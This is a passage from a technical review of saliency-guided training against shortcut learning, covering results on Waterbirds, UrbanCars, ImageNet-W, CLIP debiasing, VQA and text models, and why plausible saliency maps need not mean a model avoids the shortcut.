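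These gains are probably somewhat too high. According to the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five strengths for each objective and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, though an appendix mentions the validation set instead. The best of five strengths will look better than the ERM networks partly by chance. This selection affects every objective, so the contrast between sufficiency and the saliency constraints is more trustworthy than the size of either gain. But much of an effect as small as 1.6 points could come from the selection.

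To see what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on images that contained only the garment and on images that contained only the shortcut. The difference between the two accuracies,

$$\Phi=A_{\text{garment only}}-A_{\text{shortcut only}},$$

is positive when a network classifies better from the garment. For the square and the strongly matched backgrounds, sufficiency raised $\Phi$ more reliably than any other single objective. The effects of invariance and alignment were smaller and less regular, even though these two objectives produced the most plausible maps.

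The maps also suggest that the saliency constraints changed the gradients more than the behaviour. The constraints acted on input gradients during training. Afterwards, saliency had clearly moved onto the garment in maps from input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but less so in maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which change the input and measure the effect. A network that had stopped using the background should give more plausible maps with those methods too.

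Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity by replacing pixels with the average colour, once starting from the most salient and once from the least. If $M_i$ and $L_i$ are 1 when the prediction is still the original one after step $i$ of each sequence, and 0 otherwise, the score over $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3.$$

A faithful map should score high because removing what it marks as important changes the prediction early, while removing what it marks as unimportant does not. The last factor gives the early steps more weight.

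Fidelity did not improve with plausibility or robustness. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, training with the sufficiency objective made the ResNet more accurate on the shifted images and more reliant on the garment, but fidelity fell for all six saliency methods. When the coloured square matched the class 95% of the time, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think the map had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had. The uncorrected network's map can score well on fidelity because it highlights the square that the network uses, so a faithful map does not show that the model is good.

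The vision transformer showed the same broad pattern, with less room for improvement. The images are small and artificial. The experiment also used only one type of saliency in training, and constraining another type might change behaviour more.

### Maps on the animal, predictions from the background

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, tried to avoid training on the saliency map. They added a small layer, the gate, that gives each position in the network's last feature grid a weight between 0 and 1. They trained the gate with boxes drawn around the animals, which show where the weights should be high, and the classifier uses the weighted features. They did not include the Grad-CAM maps they later examined in the loss.

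On the CUB bird photographs, the maps located the bird better. Their localisation score rose from 0.584 to 0.715, while accuracy barely changed. But when Liang and colleagues blurred the background or added noise to it, accuracy was only slightly higher with the gate (72.0%) than without it (71.1%), a difference well within the variation between runs.

They also describe a case in which the maps are badly misleading. They built a version of a cat and dog data set in which the background correlated with the species during training. They took the animals and backgrounds from separate sets of photographs so that no trace of the original animal could remain in a background. They trained one network with the gate and another with a penalty applied directly to its saliency map. The table shows how both performed.

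| Network | Saliency inside the box | Accuracy with only the animal visible | Predictions that change when the background is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 35% | 50–52% | 74% |
| Direct saliency penalty | 62% | 50–52% | 74% |

With two equally common classes, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. The second network had most of its saliency on the animal, yet it still seems to have classified almost entirely by the background. The first is a weaker example, because 35% is not very concentrated and Liang and colleagues give no figure for an ordinary network on these images, so it is unclear how far the boxes had shifted the maps. But the background swap changes the network's input instead of measuring saliency, and its result is hard to explain unless the network relies on the background.

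A likely reason for the mismatch is that Grad-CAM shows where the evidence is in the network's last feature grid, not where in the image it came from. In a deep network, each cell of that grid can receive information from most of the image. A cell over a cat can therefore carry information about the sofa behind it, and a map that highlights this cell will appear to highlight the cat even if the evidence came from the sofa.

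### How a map can improve while the shortcut stays

Dembinsky and colleagues explain their results by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. In an ordinary network, saliency on the bird is some evidence that the network uses the bird. When training rewards saliency on the bird, the network can lower the loss either by using the bird or by changing its gradients in some other way, and the second may be easier.

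Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that for any classifier with bounded gradients, there is another that gives the same output on all the data but has almost any chosen gradient map. The proof assumes that real data vary in far fewer directions than there are pixels. Training constrains how the output changes along those few directions, but not the gradient in the others.

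They give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by $0.9\cdot\text{gender}+0.1\cdot\text{income}$. The gradient shows at once that the score depends mainly on gender. The bank then adds tax as a third input, which for every applicant is 0.4 times income, and changes the score to

$$0.9\cdot\text{gender}+0.1\cdot\text{income}+1000\,(0.4\cdot\text{income}-\text{tax}).$$

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender looks negligible.

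A saliency penalty can lead to the same kind of solution without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose that water gives the edge of a bird a blue tint $t$, which equals the background value $b$ in every photograph. With a core feature $c$, the two models

$$f_1=2c+3b,\qquad f_2=2c+3t$$

always give the same score. The squared gradient on the background is 9 for the first and 0 for the second, so a penalty on background saliency prefers the second. All of its saliency is on the bird, and it makes exactly the same mistakes when a waterbird stands on land.

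The map can also depend on which quantity the method differentiates. A classifier turns its class scores $s_k$ into probabilities by

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change, but the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g$. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this to give a classifier arbitrary input gradients without affecting its predictions. This is a problem for a penalty on the gradient of a single class score. The Ross loss avoids it by using log probabilities, and GradMask avoids it by using the difference between two scores.

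Liang and colleagues found something similar by accident. On Swin-T, a transformer, their gate raised the maps' localisation score from 0.28 to 0.90. When they recomputed the maps for the same network while blocking the gradient through the gate, which doesn't change its predictions, the score dropped to 0.26. The first maps had mostly shown the shape of the gate. On ResNet-50, the same check lowered the score only from 0.715 to 0.712, so the improvement there came from the network's features.

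Small changes to the image can also make a saliency map misleading. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to photographs that left the network's output about the same but turned the saliency map into whatever they chose, in one case a line of text announcing the manipulation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that two of the most popular methods that don't use gradients can be manipulated too. These deliberate attacks show that a good map cannot by itself rule out a shortcut, though not how often ordinary training produces a misleading one.

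Even an accurate map would not help when the shortcut lies inside the object. In the experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, the colour cast covered the garment as well as the background, so a network could use it from the garment's pixels alone. Sufficiency, which had worked best for the other two shortcuts, gave weaker and less consistent gains for the colour cast. The X-ray site task may have had the same problem, since a hospital's equipment can affect the contrast of the whole image and a circular mask removes only the edges.

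### Accuracy gains that do not need the right regions

Conversely, a saliency method sometimes improves accuracy for reasons unrelated to the regions people marked. The clearest example comes from visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. The shortcut is usually in the question. If "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport…?" in the training data, a model can do well without using the picture. VQA-CP, a standard test set, changes how common each answer is for each type of question.

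HINT and SCR train the model to be more sensitive to the parts of the picture that people marked as relevant, and both raise accuracy on this test by eight to ten points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
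| Marked as relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new in every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of region made no difference. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss works by disturbing the training, which makes the model rely less on which answers are common. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Pushing the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, a cruder disturbance, worked about as well, with an accuracy of 48.9%. On a data set where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

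Using the relevant regions did improve the maps a little, but for 70% of the questions that HINT answered correctly, the region with the highest saliency was not among the three most relevant. Friedrich and colleagues found something similar for CDEP, which kept most of its benefit with arbitrary masks. An experiment with wrong masks is easy to run, and without one it is hard to attribute a gain to the maps.

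### When better maps do go with better accuracy

One method passes this test. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) introduced the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later compared, and trained question-answering models on all four together. The table shows accuracy on test sets with a different mix of questions from the training set.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
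| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random removal of image regions | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random regions | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

With random regions, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training on all three data sets, so the gain here depended on knowing which regions matter. The gain was largest on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes and exact masks.

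Saliency constraints also did better here than in the clothing experiments. On CLEVR-XAI, alignment alone added 4.8 points and sufficiency alone added 4.1. This may be because these models receive a list of objects from a separate detector, so saliency is a score for each object instead of each pixel. With far fewer inputs, there is probably less freedom to change the gradients without changing the model's behaviour.

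Ying and colleagues nevertheless found that the plausibility of a model's maps poorly predicted its accuracy. Across models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. The full VisFIS model had the highest accuracy, but its maps were less plausible than the ordinary model's.

Ying and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they grouped about four million individual predictions by how faithful the map was. Among the most faithful maps, predictions with highly plausible maps were correct about 90% of the time, and those with very implausible maps about 12.5% of the time. Among the least faithful maps, plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy. They note that this pattern need not be causal. It fits the idea that a map that highlights the right object is informative only when it reflects what the model used.

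This is an argument for guiding training with more faithful saliency methods. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the argument for vision transformers, whose input gradients are often unstable or unfaithful, and instead uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for transformers. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports that replacing Grad-CAM with the less noisy SmoothGrad raised accuracy on SUN09, an unfamiliar collection of photographs, from 39.0% to 44.5%. Better guide maps, which show the network where to look, raised it to 45.4%, and raised accuracy on another collection, VOC2007, from 46.6% to 56.8%. Ghitu and colleagues address a related weakness, that a network can have small gradients only at the training images, by penalising gradients over a whole neighbourhood around each image.

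The target saliency map can also be better than a hand-drawn outline of, say, a bird, which only shows where the bird is. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) trains networks to find the tip of a crack in metal, and derives the target from the stress field that physics predicts around the tip. Dembinsky and colleagues cite this as a case where constraining saliency can be useful, because the target describes what causes the signal in the data.

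Some networks trained for better maps change their behaviour in the intended direction. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a vision-language model by rewarding it when its saliency falls on the relevant part of the picture. The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the researchers added noise to the foreground, and less when they added it to the background. This is better evidence than the maps because it measures the model's answers, though noise is a milder test than swapping the background.

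None of this gives developers a way to predict robustness from saliency maps. Ying and colleagues tried to predict each model's accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions from measurements on unshifted data. Accuracy on the unshifted data (ordinary accuracy) had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy under the shift. Adding the plausibility and fidelity of the maps gave 0.861, and adding three tests of how the model responds when important or unimportant objects are removed gave 0.852. Only the model's average confidence helped, raising the correlation to 0.907, and it did not help for the other type of model they tried. All these models faced the same mild shift in the mix of questions, and ordinary accuracy may be an unusually good predictor of performance under such a shift. In the clothing experiments, where a planted shortcut stopped working altogether, stronger shortcuts raised ordinary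 accuracy and lowered accuracy under the shift.

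## Several shortcuts at once, natural images, text and new domains

Waterbirds has a single shortcut, which the experimenters planted in its own region of the image. In practice, a data set may have several shortcuts, or shortcuts that nobody has identified, and the test data may come from places or styles that don't appear in training. The inputs may be text, or the model may be a large pretrained one that the developer can't afford to retrain.

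### Two shortcuts in one image

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars data set with two shortcuts. The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. They pasted each car onto an urban or country scene, with a second object beside it, such as a fireplug or a cow. In training, the scene matches the car in 95% of images, and so does the object, independently of the scene. Neither matches the car in only 0.25% of training images, or 20 of the 8,000 listed in the paper's supplement. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

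The table shows their results converted to accuracies. In the "Ordinary" column, groups are weighted as in the training set. Last Layer Ensemble is their own method.

| Method | Labels used for | Ordinary | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
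| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| *Just Train Twice*, first model stopped after one epoch | – | 95.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| *Just Train Twice*, first model stopped after two epochs | – | 94.6% | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |
| Factual and counterfactual edits | – | 96.8% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 77.4% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | – | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

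Group DRO made the classifier rely less on whichever shortcut had labels, but more on the other one. When it was trained with background labels, accuracy on images with a misleading object fell from 86.4% to 69.1%. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-A-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

*Just Train Twice*, which uses no labels in training, has the same problem. After one epoch, an ERM network's predictions match the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time, so most of its errors are on images with a misleading background. After two epochs, both figures are about 71%. The shortcut that retraining on the errors corrects therefore depends on when the first model stops training.

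None of the methods in this comparison uses saliency. The closest is Chang and colleagues' combination of factual and counterfactual edits, which was designed to use a mask of the object and did well. Li and colleagues count it among the methods that increase reliance on the background, but the drop from 82.3% to 80.8% amounts to about two test images. Methods based on object masks have an advantage here because both shortcuts lie outside the car, so a single outline excludes them.

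MaskTune has no such outline and has to find the shortcuts one at a time. In its test with two coloured patches, one round of erasing barely helped, while two rounds nearly solved the problem.

Later papers report large gains on UrbanCars with other methods. Deng and colleagues raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 82.7% with a penalty that uses labels for both shortcuts. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, training on images with the background and object swapped raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. When a generative model made the edits, accuracy reached only 72.0%, mostly because many of the edits failed to change the shortcut. The ERM baselines in the two papers differ by about 37 points, so their final scores are not comparable. Neither paper tests the Ross loss, MaskTune or Decompose-and-Compose on UrbanCars, so how well those methods work there is still unknown.

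### Why the remaining shortcut does more harm

Removing one shortcut can cause new errors even if the model's other weights stay exactly the same. *Peel, Don't Whack* shows this in a linear model whose features are independent of each other given the label. If a feature agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the training images, logistic regression gives it a vote of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The model is right when the votes for the correct class outweigh the votes against it. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of training images, and the background and the object each agree with it in 95%. The votes are then 2.20, 2.94 and 2.94. The table shows the total for the correct class when the core feature points to that class.

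| What misleads | No shortcut removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Object only | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Background and object | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

When only the object is misleading, the background's contribution cancels the object's, and the model classifies the image correctly. Without the background, the model misclassifies the image. The lowest total still rises, from −3.69 to −0.75. In this model, removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on some groups, but it never lowers worst-group accuracy.

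The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature contributes more to the prediction than the remaining shortcuts combined. At that point, a developer can leave the weak shortcuts in place.

A version of Waterbirds with an added watermark shows the same pattern in photographs. The background matched the label in 95% of training images and the watermark in 90%. Training on images with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising the watermark as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

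Having many shortcuts also makes each one harder to detect. In an experiment with eight, one test changed a single shortcut at a time and checked whether the predicted class changed. It detected no shortcuts in three of five runs, because the other shortcuts kept the prediction the same. Measuring the change in the class score instead detected all eight. A developer who uses occlusion to check for shortcuts should therefore look at the score as well as the predicted class.

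### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that was already present in ImageNet. Many training images in the "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, and saliency maps of a ResNet-50 highlighted it. To test whether networks relied on the watermark, the researchers added a transparent one to every ImageNet validation image and called the resulting test set ImageNet-W. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Every model they tested lost accuracy, by 10.7 points on average. CLIP lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points when used without further training.

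They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images edited to disrupt one shortcut at a time. The table shows how much each network still relies on three shortcuts. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training images | Overall change with watermark | Carton change with watermark | Change with restyled textures | Change with mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
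| Random watermarks | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Restyled textures | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Swapped backgrounds | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Each edit reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted but did little to reduce reliance on the others. Li and colleagues also conclude that suppressing one shortcut strengthened another, but the evidence is much weaker here than on UrbanCars. The validation set has 50 images per class, so the rise from +30 to +36 for cartons amounts to only three images, and the increases in reliance on the background are half a point or less.

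Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate last layer for each kind of image edit and one for unedited images. Another classifier predicts which kind of shift an image shows and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. The method needs no shortcut labels, but the developer must know every shortcut in advance and have a way to edit it.

Deng and colleagues tested whether suppressing a watermark also helps with unrelated shifts. They added a watermark to half of the ImageNet training images and penalised differences between the average features of marked and unmarked images in each class. Accuracy on watermarked test images rose from 52.6% to 75.6%, with no loss on clean images. On four other shifts, accuracy changed by less than two points. Their penalty uses watermark labels instead of saliency, but a saliency method that suppressed only the watermark would probably also do little for other shifts.

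### Core risk minimisation on ImageNet

Singla and colleagues applied saliency-based training to natural images with no planted shortcut. They used the masks from the larger version of Salient ImageNet. Their objective, *core risk minimisation* (CoRM), adds random noise outside the core region. If $c$ is the core mask and $z$ is Gaussian noise, training minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+z\odot(1-c)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

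The noise makes the surroundings less useful without removing them completely, and $\sigma$ controls how much context remains. For an image with no mask, $c$ is 1 everywhere and the objective reduces to ERM, so the network can still learn from useful surroundings, such as the flame that hides a match.

The best version of CoRM combined the noise with a penalty on input gradients outside the core region. It raised *core accuracy*, which is accuracy with noise outside the core region, by 12 percentage points over ERM. Accuracy on clean images also rose, by 0.58 points.

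However, CoRM trains on the same kind of corruption that the core accuracy test uses, so some of the 12 points may reflect tolerance of noise rather than less reliance on the surroundings. Comparing CoRM with a network trained on noise over the whole image would help separate the two effects.

*Relative core sensitivity* partly addresses this problem. It compares core accuracy, $a_C$, with the accuracy $a_S$ when noise covers the core region instead:

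$$\text{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_C+a_S}{2}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for two accuracies with that average, so the score lies between −1 and 1. A model with accuracies of 80% and 60% scores 0.20/0.60, or about 0.33. A model with 55% and 35% has the same 20-point gap but scores 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, because a much larger gap was possible. A model that tolerates noise everywhere has two high, similar accuracies and a score near zero.

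Tests with noise can also disagree with tests on natural images. Singla and colleagues used noise and found that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy between natural images with strong and weak spurious features, and found that adversarially trained models were the least biased of the 89 they tested. Wang's group argues that corrupting a region makes an image unlike anything the model has seen. Both groups found that CLIP relies heavily on spurious features.

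Wang and colleagues also retrained existing last layers on the images in each class where the spurious features were weakest, such as otters on land. This narrowed the gap between images with strong and weak spurious features, with little loss of validation accuracy. The method requires labels for units but no mask during training. Because the test images are natural, the result is better evidence for ordinary use than a test with noise.

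### New combinations, places and styles

Some test sets contain groups that are missing from training, such as waterbirds on land when the training images show waterbirds and land but never together. Others come from new domains, such as photographs from a new hospital or drawings of dogs, and can differ from everything in the training set.

In the MetaShift experiment in *Decompose-and-Compose*, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues train a classifier on images of cats and dogs with sofas, beds, benches and bikes, then test it on images with backgrounds that do not occur in training. Their method can only combine animals with backgrounds from the training set, so its 17-point gain in worst-group accuracy suggests that the classifier learned to rely more on the animal in general. But this is one small data set, and any network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on cats and dogs in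 many places.

The superclass method of Liu and colleagues is designed for combinations that are missing from training. It has three main parts:

1. A *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them, learns a representation $z$. The training loss encourages the entries of $z$ to describe independent properties of the image.
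2. The method splits $z$ into a relevant part and an irrelevant part, and trains a separate classifier on each.
3. A penalty compares each classifier's saliency map with a map from CLIP.

If $L$ is CLIP's map for a prompt such as "a bird", and $L_{\text{rel}}$ and $L_{\text{irr}}$ are the two classifiers' maps, the penalty is

$$\|L-L_{\text{rel}}\|^2+\|(1-L)-L_{\text{irr}}\|^2.$$

The method gives the background its own part of the representation, so the autoencoder can reconstruct the background without passing it to the bird classifier. At test time, the method discards that part and its classifier. Weight decay on the remaining classifier encourages it to use many features of the bird instead of one.

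Liu and colleagues report that the advantage over other methods is largest when new groups appear at test time or the shortcut is especially strong. The 83.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without exceptions supports this. But a map of where the bird is cannot correct for changes in how the bird looks, such as those caused by a different camera or drawing style.

Saliency has produced only small gains on some such shifts, such as Chang and colleagues' photographs from new camera sites. On others, such as Chen and colleagues' artistic renditions, the gains are hard to attribute to the choice of regions. The X-ray experiments gave only weak evidence that saliency helped when the hospital changed.

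### CLIP and other pretrained vision models

Retraining large pretrained models takes a lot of compute, so most methods leave the network frozen and change its features, its inputs or a few internal units. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested several of these methods on frozen CLIP features. Among the UrbanCars groups where both shortcuts mislead, an ordinary linear classifier reached 38.7% accuracy on the worst group. Three methods that use a language model to guess the shortcuts and then remove the matching directions from the features reached only 3.2%, 8.1% and 11.3%. Each of these groups has about 62 test images, so the linear classifier's accuracy has a standard error of around six points, but the differences are much larger than that.

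Guessing the wrong shortcuts explained only part of the low accuracy. When Mertia and colleagues gave two of the methods the true shortcuts, accuracy rose to 17.7% and 21.0%, still below that of the uncorrected features. They suggest that the directions for the background and the object overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Projecting out one direction then leaves $\sqrt{1-0.58^2}$, or 81%, of the length of the other, and the classifier can rely on what remains. Removing several directions may also remove information about the cars.

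SEM, another method in their comparison, suppresses individual units of a sparse code that respond about as much to 328 neutral captions as to descriptions of a class. It chooses units by their response to text rather than by their effect on the classifier. The table shows worst-group accuracy when CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text prompts. BFFHQ is a data set of faces labelled by age, with a demographic attribute as the shortcut, and BAR is a data set of actions that usually occur in particular places.

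| Method | UrbanCars, both mislead | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no correction | 0.0% | 39.6% | 37.6% | 74.7% |
| SEM | 61.3% | 52.3% | 88.4% | 66.2% |

The gains on UrbanCars and BFFHQ are impressive for a method that needs no shortcut labels. On BAR, though, suppressing the same kind of unit made the model worse, perhaps because the place sometimes helps identify the action.

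Masking the input has similarly mixed effects. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) divided each image into segments, erased those they took to be background, and kept only half of the image patches. Worst-group accuracy rose by 82.5% of its value for unmasked CLIP on UrbanCars and 25.6% on Waterbirds, but fell by 39.7% on MetaShift and 70.0% on ImageNet-9, the source of the Background Challenge. Average accuracy across eight data sets fell from 79.9% to 48.2%, so applying this masking everywhere would be a bad idea.

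To predict when masking will help, Zawish and Davy measure how similar the background and object patches are to a text prompt such as "a photo of a bird". They recommend masking only if the background is more similar. This rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect on seven of eight data sets, counting one on which accuracy was 0% with and without masking.

But the prediction may be largely circular. When Zawish and Davy expect the shortcut to be in the background, they define the object as the segment *least* similar to the prompt, which makes the background more similar almost by construction. For CelebA, where they expect the shortcut to be on the face, they reverse the rule. So the measure's sign seems mostly to reflect where they already believed the shortcut was.

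Other researchers change *attention heads* inside CLIP's image network, which are units that each gather information from selected patches. The image's final representation is a sum that includes every head's contribution, so Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, can measure how much each head supports one class over another. On images where the bird and background don't match, they compare the heads that matter most when CLIP is wrong with those that matter most when it is right. They replace the output of each head linked to errors with its average over the data set, and strengthen class information in the heads linked to correct answers. They report gains of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over other methods that need no training. To find the heads, the method needs group labels or CLIP's own guesses at those labels.

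*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) deletes learned directions instead of heads. On Waterbirds, this raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 36.6%, and overall accuracy from 68.8% to 70.1%. Deleting random directions changed almost nothing, so the choice of directions mattered. But 36.6% is the best result from 36 combinations of layer and autoencoder, many of which gave no gain, and it is still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

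A head that attends to a shortcut may also have no measurable effect on the output. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head in a chest X-ray model that places 34.6% of its attention on written annotations in 62% of clinical images. Painting over the annotations usually reduced this attention, which confirms that the head responds to them. Yet deleting the head had no more effect on images with annotations than on images without them. Other heads may carry the same information, or the model may not use the annotations in its diagnoses. Checking whether the diagnoses change when the annotations are removed from the images would distinguish these explanations.

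### Text and language models

One practical advantage of using saliency penalties on text is that people can mark the relevant words exactly. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) studied penalties that push a language model to rely on the words people gave as reasons for a label. The tasks were judging whether a text is positive or negative, and *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models were tested on new data sets for the same tasks, on examples edited slightly so that the correct label changed, and on simple checks of particular abilities. The penalties made little difference on data like the training data, but could give large gains on the new tests, even when people had marked only some of the examples.

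This result is encouraging because it goes beyond planted words like those in Decoy IMDB. But new data sets differ from the old ones in many ways, so a gain on them doesn't show which shortcut the penalty suppressed, or whether it suppressed one at all.

HANS, a test set for natural language inference, targets known shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share most of their words. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a model trained in the ordinary way scored 59.0% on HANS, and training on 12 kinds of rewritten sentence raised this to 64.7%. Training only on the rewrites that seemed to target the model's shortcuts gave at most 62.8%, so identifying the shortcuts gave no benefit here over training on all the rewrites. The selection procedure based on the model's mistakes found only features of writing style.

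Evidence on large language models is scarce. The Decoy IMDB and SHIFT experiments used models far smaller than those in wide use today. SHIFT also requires people to judge units by hand, which may be much harder in a model with many more units. *Saliency-R1* tested a more modern vision-language model, but only with noise. These experiments do not show whether saliency-guided suppression would make a current language model more robust.
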